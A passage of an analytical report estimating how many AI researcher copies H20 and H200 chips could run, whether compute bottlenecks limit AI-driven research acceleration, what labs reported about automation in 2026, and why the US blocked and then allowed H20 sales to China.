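The speed of 50 tokens a second is also an assumption, and DeepSeek's users got less than half of it. At 21 tokens a second, the same fleet-wide output would support 5.1 million slower copies per 100,000 chips. At 50, the chips would have to work in smaller batches and would produce fewer tokens in total, so the estimate of 2.1 million copies is still too high.

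DeepSeek's traffic was ordinary chat and programming requests, with 3.6 tokens of input for each token of output. More than half of that input came from a cache, leaving 1.6 tokens of fresh input per token of output. The median turn in AgentX, the benchmark of recorded coding sessions, has about 320 tokens of input for each token of output. Even with 96% of that input cached, an agent needs about 13 tokens of fresh input per token of output.

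### 100,000 H20s and 100,000 H200s

The table below uses a common workload of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, with nothing cached. Both sets of measurements come from DeepSeek-R1.

For the H20, the figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran two prefill groups of eight chips for every decode group of 16, so half of their chips generated no output. Their tests used inputs of 4,096 tokens, and inputs of 8,000 need an even larger share of prefill. Each H20 processes about 2,060 tokens a second in prefill, so the eight input tokens for each output token take 3.9 milliseconds of one chip's time. Generating the output token takes another 2.4 milliseconds at Ant Group's fastest service level. Each chip therefore averages about 160 output tokens a second, with each copy generating 35.

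SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* lists 982 tokens a second per H200 when each user gets 50 a second. The page prices these as "total tokens", so the figure appears to include input. With eight input tokens for every output token, a ninth of the total is output, or about 109 tokens a second.

| | H20 at 35 tokens/s per copy | H200 at 30 tokens/s per copy | H200 at 50 tokens/s per copy |
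|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second per chip | 160 | 154 | 109 |
| Copies per chip | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Copies on 100,000 chips, fully used, all for research | 450,000 | 510,000 | 220,000 |
| The same at 82% utilisation | 370,000 | 420,000 | 180,000 |
| The same with 6% of chips for research | 22,000 | 25,000 | 11,000 |

The bottom row is about 150 to 350 times smaller than 3.7 million.

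The table isn't good evidence that the H20 matches the H200. The H20 column combines separate prefill and decode results from a heavily tuned production system, assumes a perfect balance between the two stages and ignores the slowdown from longer inputs. The H200 column comes from a general benchmark. In the closer comparison described earlier, the H100 was about three times as fast as the H20. If the H200 had the same advantage at this speed, 100,000 H200s would run about 1.4 million copies at full use, not 510,000, although the H100 test allowed longer delays.

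### Which term matters most

Of the technical terms, throughput per chip varies most, mainly because of input length. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all of the world's GB200s and GB300s, about 3.4 million chips, could produce while giving each user at least 35 a second. The total was 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. If each copy runs at 35 tokens a second, that is about 170 copies per chip with the shorter input and about four with the longer one.

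In Epoch AI's model, the chip processes all the input. Real agents avoid much of this work by caching. On the figures in the previous section, an H20 serving AgentX traffic would generate about 70 tokens a second with 96% of the input cached and about 220 with 99.2% cached. The table's figure of 160 is between these. A difference of a few percentage points in the cache hit rate can therefore change the number of researchers by a factor of three.

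The speed of each copy matters nearly as much. SemiAnalysis measured only 249 total tokens a second per H200 when each user received 100 tokens a second. At that speed, 100,000 H200s would run about 28,000 copies at full use, compared with 510,000 at 30 tokens a second. Each copy would write 3.3 times as fast, but there would be about one-eighteenth as many.

A chip can also run fewer copies of a larger model, and a developer would presumably want its best model, often a large one, to do the research. In Dean's calculation for a hypothetical 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, a model of 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 5 terabytes, miscellaneous uses take 1.8, and the remaining 11 hold the caches of 440 copies. Doubling the model's size would leave 6 terabytes, enough for only 240 copies, even if each copy's cache stayed the same size.

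Utilisation matters least, because research agents can work at night, when customers use the service less. DeepSeek already moved servers to research at night, so the 18% gap between its average and peak use was not wasted capacity.

Each company chooses what share of its chips to use for research, and that choice is hard to predict because paying customers want the same capacity. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that 100,000 H200s would let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reportedly has. A company that used all its chips this way would have none left to run copies of an AI researcher. Customers also increasingly want agents. According to vLLM, OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT together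 as of June 2026.

Running AI researchers on all of the chips instead of 6% would multiply the number of copies by 17, so the share matters about as much as throughput. The share is also easier to change than throughput, since a company could do it in a day. Dean keeps the share at 6% because a larger one would produce many researchers without enough compute for their experiments.

### What AI 2027 forecast, and what happened

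AI 2027's *Research* page summarises the forecast as hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants working inside one company by 2027. Dean forecasts 300,000 copies in the first quarter of that year, each writing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 copies each writing 430 tokens a second by the fourth quarter. Dean puts human thinking at about ten words a second, or roughly 13 tokens, so the first-quarter copies would think nearly 20 times as fast as a person.

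The calculation starts from memory bandwidth. Dean assumes 1,000 inference chips that the leading company would design itself, with the combined bandwidth of 200,000 H100s. A chip running 440 copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model reads 16 terabytes per decode step. Each chip moves 720 terabytes a second, enough for 45 steps, so the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. At the other extreme, the company could spread each instance of the model over ten chips with a batch of ten, which would give it 1,000 copies writing 1,350 tokens a second each.

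These are upper limits, and the first, 440 copies per chip, depends on the key-value cache being about ten times smaller than standard, which Dean doesn't state. Each copy has 20,000 tokens of context in a model with 250 layers and 50,000 numbers per layer. At 4 bits a number, a standard cache would take about 250 gigabytes per copy, so only 44 copies would fit on a chip. The smaller cache is realistic, since DeepSeek's compression method already saves over 90%.

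Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that real chips also used only about 30% of their rated bandwidth. At that rate, Dean's 440,000 copies would each write about 14 tokens a second, or roughly human thinking speed. Dean also leaves out speculative decoding, which could make them up to three times faster, and prefill, which may be the largest omission for agents.

Dean's forecast of compute supply has held up well so far. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25 times a year. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a finding from November 2026 that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year and the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times. Dean also expected compute to concentrate in the leading companies, and estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 11% of the world's total at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts their share at 20–30%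 in 2025.

Nobody can yet check the forecasts of how many copies will run, because the first is for early 2027. But the fleets that companies reported in the summer of 2026 were much smaller than the forecast numbers.

### The fleets that exist

The best public figure comes from Anthropic. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company's busiest internal platform had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any given moment in August 2026. That is a tenth of Dean's figure for early 2027. A tenfold increase in half a year is conceivable at the pace of 2026. By June 2026, median Codex use among OpenAI's research staff had risen to 56 times its November 2025 level.

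The gap is much larger in tokens. Anthropic screens every action its agents take before it happens, and in August it made more than a billion of these checks. If they all came from the 30,000 agents, each agent took about 45 actions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. At the median AgentX reply of 444 tokens, each agent would average between five and six tokens a second and spend most of its time reading or waiting for a program or a person. Dean's 300,000 copies, at 230 tokens a second each, would write about 400 times as much as this fleet. The estimate is crude because it applies the median reply from one set of coding sessions to every action at Anthropic, but the gap would still be very large if the estimate were off by several times.

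This matters for the formula because the table's figures are for agents that write without pause. By the previous section's estimate, an H20 can handle 560 to 1,800 agent turns an hour, or 12 to 40 agents at 45 turns an hour each. If Anthropic's agents ran on a model like DeepSeek's, 750 to 2,400 H20s could serve all 30,000, though Anthropic's own models may need considerably more. After the same deductions for utilisation and share, 100,000 H20s could support 60,000 to 200,000 agents at this pace, compared with 22,000 in the table. Many of the waiting agents would have to keep their caches in slower memory.

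OpenAI reports how long its agents work rather than how many there are. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. That is about 25 hours of agent time per researcher per day, equivalent to one agent running around the clock. Tunguz estimates that a typical researcher runs four agents in parallel, in which case each would run for about six hours a day. At OpenAI's rate, 30,000 agents would correspond to a research staff of about 30,000 people, more than any AI company is likely to have. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably counting different things, and Anthropic's figure includes engineering work.

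OpenAI's spending figures give another way to convert chips into a number of researchers. The median researcher's $600 a day would rent about nine H200s around the clock at the $2.82 an hour that IFP lists, so 100,000 H200s could equip about 11,000 human researchers. The heaviest tenth of OpenAI's researchers each use more than $7,000 a day, and the same chips could equip fewer than 1,000 of them. The dollar amounts are at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which presumably include a profit, so in practice the chips could equip more researchers than this. This may be a more useful count than the number of AI copies, because in 2026 the agents mostly work for human researchers.

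### Why a copy is not a human researcher

A copy of an AI model can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week. At 50 tokens a second, it also writes nearly four times as fast as a person thinks, by Dean's estimate. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that one copy does the work of about 16 people.

But this formula measures text produced rather than research done, so a run that fails after six hours counts as much as one that succeeds. Faster thinking doesn't shorten a training experiment, and the agent has to wait for it as a person would. An agent may also start subagents, each of which takes up space on a chip, so one piece of work can use several copies. An owner may also run many attempts at the same problem and keep the best, and needing 16 attempts to get one usable result would cancel the whole advantage.

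Human review is another limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. Adding agents would then lengthen the queue for review, unless the company also trusts AI systems with more of that work.

The number of copies needed to replace a researcher also depends on the size of the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, compares how far agents and humans get on the same budget. Agents do better on small budgets and humans do better on large ones, because the returns on extra spending diminish sooner for agents. A few copies may therefore replace a researcher on a small job, while even a much larger number may be unable to do so on a long project. The tests METR cites for this date from 2024 and 2025, and agents have improved since. METR expects agents to eventually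 keep up with humans at large budgets. It would then measure them the way one measures spending on human research, for example by how many dollars it takes to make a model 1% more efficient.

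## Do more AI researchers produce proportionally more research?

METR's comparison concerns agents working on one task at a time. A laboratory that adds thousands of copies faces a further limit, because all its researchers share the same chips for testing ideas. AI research is largely empirical, so someone with an idea for training models with less compute usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. If a laboratory has enough experiment compute to keep 1,000 researchers busy and grows to 10,000, the extra 9,000 may produce plenty of ideas, but most of those ideas will have to wait to be tested.

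More researchers almost certainly don't produce proportionally more research if the compute for experiments stays fixed. How far short they fall depends mostly on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

### The production function

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. Here it combines research labour L (people plus researcher copies) and experiment compute K into one quantity of research effort:

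F(K, L) = (γ × K^r + (1 − γ) × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use 2% more compute per worker if σ is 2, but only 0.5% more if σ is 0.5. The inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

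Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights, and the laboratory then multiplies its research labour by ten without adding experiment compute. With σ at 0.5, r is −1, and

F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

Further copies can only shrink the second term towards zero, so output can never exceed 1/0.5 = 2. With σ at 2, r is ½, and

F = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3

with no ceiling. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

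| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

Even if labour could replace compute perfectly, ten times the labour would produce only 5.5 times the output, because compute supplies half of the starting output. These results depend on the assumption that labour and compute have equal weights. If labour had a weight of 0.8 and the elasticity were 0.5, ten times the labour would produce 3.6 times the output, and no amount of labour could raise output above 5 times its starting level.

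Research effort then has to turn into better algorithms, and more is lost on the way. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write this step as

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a scaling factor. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 0.5, the 4.3 above would shrink to 2.1. The exponent φ captures whether new ideas get harder or easier to find as algorithms improve.

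### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded as computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the companies raised compute per employee more than proportionally, compute and labour are substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58 and implied that ten times the labour would produce about 4.6 times the research effort.

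Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Models grew so fast that a test close in size to the largest training run became more expensive over the period, even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean extra copies add nothing without extra experiments.

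I would not put much weight on either number. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, in every company and every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Under this assumption, training compute appears on both sides of their equation, so the regression only has to explain headcount. It could find an elasticity of 2 only if, at a given level of training compute, companies employed 2% fewer people for every 1% rise in relative wages, which fast-growing companies were unlikely to do.

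The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the second check moves the estimate from above 1 to below it, though only by about one standard error.

Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. Some evidence suggests that they often don't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms made small training runs 1.5 times as efficient each year and frontier-scale runs 2.5 times as efficient. A laboratory that tested only small models could miss improvements that appear only at large scale. But researchers may have found mostly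 large-scale improvements because their employers were building large models. If so, the pattern might change if the companies stopped building larger models.

Whether research could accelerate without new chips also depends on σ. In Whitfill and Wu's model, better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, which then improve the algorithms further. If σ is above 1, this loop accelerates without limit when φ + λ is greater than 1, which earlier research found possible. If σ is below 1, it does so only if φ itself is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because ideas would then get easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could have produced acceleration without limit.

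### Davidson's replies to the bottleneck objection

Sceptics of rapid acceleration often use values of σ from other industries, where estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87. The figure for American manufacturing is about 0.7, which would cap progress at roughly six times its current pace. Tom Davidson responds to them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough.

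Davidson's most concrete reply is that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the previous ten years, even as large experiments became scarcer. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell. If such experiments were a hard limit, progress should have slowed. I think this is a good argument against an elasticity of zero. It is weaker evidence about how high the elasticity is, because the companies were also hiring quickly and nobody knows how much of the progress came from the new staff.

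Davidson also asks how much faster AI software would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today and the chips stayed the same. They could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, shrink those that don't need to be large and optimise every part of the software. He finds a maximum below ten times the current pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, which leads him to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this on his own judgement and conversations with researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could answer that the maximum is low.

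Several of his other points are reasons to distrust the borrowed figures:

- Economists usually measure elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many factors of ten.
- Elasticities tend to be higher over long periods, because firms reorganise to use whatever has become abundant. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.
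- AI can improve by many routes, such as better data or better software around the model, and only one of them needs to escape the shortage of compute.

He adds that the factory estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. I think this is right, but it doesn't help the argument about exported chips much, because an extra H20 lets its owner run more copies of the model it already has without making them smarter.

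Davidson concludes that scarce compute probably won't matter much in the early stages but could well matter later. He estimates a 10–40% chance that software progress alone will deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

His own range for σ implies that ten times the labour would produce about three times the research, while most of the sceptics' figures imply about twice as much. The two sides disagree enormously about the effect of a million-fold increase in labour, but their estimates are fairly close for the increases that a few hundred thousand chips could bring.

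### How laboratories divide their chips

A company's spending is some evidence of the value of extra copies. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory minimises its costs, the share of its research budget spent on an input equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. Suppose agents take 6% of the budget, which is the share of chips that Dean guessed for 2027. Then 1% more copies would add 0.06% to research effort and, if that elasticity stayed constant, ten times the copies would add about 15%. If agents took 30% of the budget, ten times the copies would double research effort.

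No company publishes that share, and Cunningham and colleagues could find no data on how much any laboratory spends on inference for its own research. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it was at most 1% in January. The budget method would therefore have given extra copies almost no value in January and possibly a high value by July.

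The split between experiments and final training runs is better known. Epoch AI estimated that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the training runs that produced its released models, and 90% went to experiments. Later estimates for Chinese companies found similar ratios. On this definition, experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed they used a third as much as final runs. The definitions may differ, but the size of the gap shows that outsiders know little about how much compute goes to experiments, which the whole argument depends on.

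These figures fit the view that experiments are the larger need. The companies could have spent more on researchers but chose to give each one a great deal of compute. However, the estimates mostly predate useful agents, and in 2024 a company couldn't turn spare chips into extra researchers.

A company that can do so has to divide one stock of chips between agents and experiments, and the best division depends on σ. Suppose a laboratory with equal weights starts with half its chips on each, and better software then triples the number of agents each chip can run. If σ is 0.5, the laboratory should cut the agents' share to 37%, and its research output rises by 61%. If σ is 2, it should raise the agents' share to 75%, and its output doubles. So when agents and experiments are complements, much of the benefit of efficient inference comes from freeing chips for experiments.

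### Can H20s free better chips for experiments?

The same reasoning applies to buying chips that are good at inference. The H20 is weak at training, but it could still speed up experiments if it ran the agents, freeing better chips for that work.

Suppose a Chinese developer has 100,000 H800s, with half running agents and half running experiments, and buys 100,000 H20s. An H20 does roughly a third as much inference on large models as an H100 and has 15% of the H100's processing power. I assume the H800 matches the H100 at both jobs. The H20s would then be worth about 15,000 H800s for running experiments and about 33,000 for running agents. If they ran agents, the developer could move some 17,000 H800s to experiments. It would have a third more capacity for both agents and experiments, and research output would rise by a third whatever the value of σ.

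So the claim holds up in principle. Used this way, an H20 is worth about twice as much as its training performance suggests.

The gain depends, though, on agents already using better chips. If agents used only 6% of the H800s, 18,000 H20s would replace all of those, and the developer would gain 6% more experiment compute. The remaining H20s could run extra agents, with diminishing returns, or do experiments more slowly than H800s. They could also serve paying customers. For a company with a popular product, that would probably free more H800s than using H20s for research agents.

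The two kinds of work also overlap. Reinforcement learning experiments consist partly of inference, which an H20 can do directly, so its value for these experiments lies somewhere between the 15% and the third.

Companies seem able to reassign chips quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59.2% in the following week, while other models' allocation rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. Although the chips moved between models rather than from agents to experiments, the episode suggests that a laboratory soon finds other work for idle chips.

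### Many copies of a weaker model

The formula counts every copy equally, although copies of more capable models contribute more. Cunningham and colleagues propose calculating the effective number of AI researchers as inference compute multiplied by a quality factor that rises with the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks. Using an older study of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute, they put the exponent on capability at 0.15 to 0.3. One ECI point is then equivalent to 16–35% more copies, so a developer whose model was five points behind would need 2.1 to 4.5 times as many copies to keep up.

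The exchange rate is shaky because it combines two studies of different tasks and model generations. It also can't hold over large gaps in capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the formula implies that between 11 and 120 copies of the older model could replace one copy of the newer one. But no number of copies would be enough for a long project that the older model can't do at all.

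*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in its model. Better technology has two separate effects in the model, increasing the research input that each chip supplies and shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of any one kind holds back total research. Adding chips increases the input for tasks that AI can already do, but it doesn't enable AI to do the others.

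If AI did 26% of a laboratory's work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), however many copies of the AI the laboratory ran. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic's queue for human code review is an example of it.

Human direction is another scarce input. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found growth in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning still accounted for a minimal share of the output. People at OpenAI set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

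### What the companies measured in 2026

The 26% in that calculation is Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads. It comes from the company's R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it leads. Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and found that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

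Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. A larger problem for this question is that the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. A company could raise its score by handing agents tasks that had never slowed the research down.

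Anthropic makes a much smaller claim about speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI makes its research significantly faster, but that it doesn't yet believe AI has produced a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any moment that month.

Other evidence appears to show larger gains. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if a line of code is as useful as it used to be, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. In a survey Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's technical staff estimated their own speed-up at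 about four times.

Surveys of this sort are poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on one, criticised its sample size, framing and broad questions, and noted that calibrated answers are generally hard to get. But the two kinds of figure don't contradict each other, because researchers who work four times as fast still share the same compute for experiments. In the production function with equal weights, quadrupling labour multiplies output by 1.6 if σ is 0.5 and by 2 if σ is 1. If staff were four times as productive and research moved less than twice as fast, the elasticity would be below 1. I treat this as a hint at most, because the fourfold figure is probably too high.

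OpenAI has similar evidence. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown a lot, so the agents may not have caused the increase. A clearer sign of saved time is that researchers posted fewer questions in an internal technical support channel, and one team stopped holding help sessions because attendance had fallen.

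OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. To complete ten times as many of these tasks, a laboratory would need either far more human attention or agents that require less of it. OpenAI also lists compute as a limit and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

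### An outside test of open-ended research

All of these figures come from companies describing their own work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test on questions that have no score to optimise. The test used the central research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was designed for. Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 of model usage, separate credits for graphics chips and open access to the web. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

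The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven researchers' collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the human authors' own, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

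Both agents also finished with more than half of their model-usage budget unspent, though the instructions encouraged them to use it, so more inference compute would not have helped them. A hundred copies might have produced one good paper between them, but someone would have had to find it. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers rejected every draft in the agents' self-review, which could mean that they recognise poor work or that they reject everything. If they can recognise good work, many attempts followed by automatic selection might succeed where one fails, and a large stock of inference chips would become much more valuable for research.

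Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't seem specific to one model or the software around it.

Agents do much better on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people at optimisation problems when the people have 8 to 40 hours. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of AI development consists of such checkable tasks. If most of it does, their test understates what extra copies of an agent can contribute.

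Even then, the gains from easily checked work may run out. If a training run's cost has two equal parts and AI can improve only one of them, making that part free would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than others, producing spurts of progress that stall when the other parts become the main cost.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

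The argument for restricting inference chips also relies on a lead in AI researchers compounding over time. Cunningham and colleagues call the strong form of this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute. Whether it happens depends on three numbers multiplied together:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

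They estimate the first number from history. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort raised efficiency by roughly the same percentage, and the return is about 1. The third number is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the ECI. The second then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model one ECI point better would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

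They tested this using the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025 when agents gave little measurable help, and Claude Opus 4.8. If research had sped up fourfold, as the staff survey reported, productivity would have risen about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and the survey results are probably too high. Anthropic's statement that its research is less than twice as fast lowers the figure to about 4%.

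This conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. Another estimate in the same paper is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages of development, not threefold. If research inputs still triple each year, the return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the 9% figure would exceed but the 4% figure would not. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the gain per point is increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

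The calculation holds compute fixed, so it leaves out a second feedback loop, in which a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips for both agents and experiments. The extra chips ease the bottleneck that limits the first loop. For a Chinese laboratory, the second loop works only if someone can sell it the chips. Training time also slows progress, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, because each new generation of models could take months to train however many researchers there are.

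Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for data the companies already have or could easily collect. They want to know how much each company spends on researchers, experiments and inference for its own research, and how much progress its managers would expect from doubling one of these while the others stayed fixed. The managers' answers would be rough, but they would be direct evidence about σ, which nobody has yet measured well.

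## Why did Washington block the H20 in April 2025 and allow it again in July?

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July it promised to grant licences. Officials said the change was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets and was meant to keep Chinese developers using American chips, but neither reason addresses the concern about supercomputers. China then discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few.

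### How Nvidia designed the H20

Nvidia made the H20 from the same large piece of silicon as the H100 and cut its processing power by 85%. Wccftech (2023) listed the H20's performance density as 2.9, against 19.4 for the H100. Dividing each chip's TPP by its density gives an area of about 816 square millimetres for both. The large area helped keep the H20 outside the licensing rules, because a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more needed a licence once its density reached 3.2. A cheaper, 500-square-millimetre chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 would have had a density of 4.7 and needed a licence.

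The H20 was therefore about 1% under one threshold and 9% under the other. Patel and colleagues, who had thought the October 2023 rules closed every loophole, wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line". Nvidia broke no rule, even though the H20 had more memory and bandwidth than the H100.

### How many China bought

Nvidia began shipping the H20 in February 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China* reported that analysts expected Nvidia to sell over a million H20s that year at $12,000 to $13,000 each, while Huawei was on course to sell about 550,000 of its Ascend 910B. The forecast seems to have been about right, since Epoch AI cites later analyst estimates of roughly one million H20s and more than $12 billion in revenue for 2024.

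ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* gives a lower estimate. It counts at least one million AI chips added in China in 2024, 70% of them from Nvidia, or about 700,000 Nvidia chips of all kinds. That figure is a minimum, and some of the million H20s may still have been in warehouses or in transit at the end of the year.

In the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, Nvidia (2025) sold another $4.6 billion of H20s, or about 400,000 chips at Epoch AI's average price of $11,400. Epoch AI also estimates that the H20 made up about 13% of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing between February 2024 and April 2025, which implies a total of about 1.5 million chips. Most of China's H20s were therefore already there, or on their way, when the government blocked the chip.

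### The Institute for Progress's case

In early April 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. The Institute for Progress calculated that this would buy about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that the reported size of the orders was about right. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It said in May that the new restriction had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion and that it would lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. The three figures add up to about $15.1 billion. They also suggest that Nvidia had delivered some of the ordered chips before the restriction took effect.

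The institute warned that the order was more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis and then the world's largest AI cluster. That comparison counts chips, but Colossus ran on H100s. By TPP, 1.3 million H20s equal about 200,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus. For inference, they would match considerably more H100s. Inference was the institute's main concern because developers had begun to use it for synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

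The case for the April block did not include automated researchers, although Somala had made that argument a month earlier. As estimated earlier in this report, 100,000 H20s could run 22,000 researcher copies with 6% of the chips doing research. At that rate, the whole order would have run about 290,000 copies of a Chinese model.

The institute also argued that every H20 deprived an American buyer of a better chip, since Nvidia could sell everything its suppliers could make. Patel and colleagues give this some support. Of the three chips Nvidia designed for China in 2023, only the H20 needed CoWoS, an advanced packaging process that was in short supply. But the argument applies only to chips Nvidia hadn't made yet. Nvidia later wrote off billions of dollars in H20 stock and purchase commitments, so blocking the sale didn't turn much of that material into chips for American companies.

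The legal case relied on the end-use rule for supercomputers. The rule applies when the chip is on a list of covered items, the destination is under an American arms embargo, and the buyer is using the chip in a supercomputer. The H20 met the first condition, because the list includes any processor that performs at least 8 trillion operations a second and the H20 performs 296 trillion. China is under such an embargo, which met the second. For the third, the institute relied on its limit of about 2,700 H20s per site. To stay legal, the three companies would have had to spread their order over almost 500 sites, which the institute thought very unlikely.

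### Does the size of the order show a violation?

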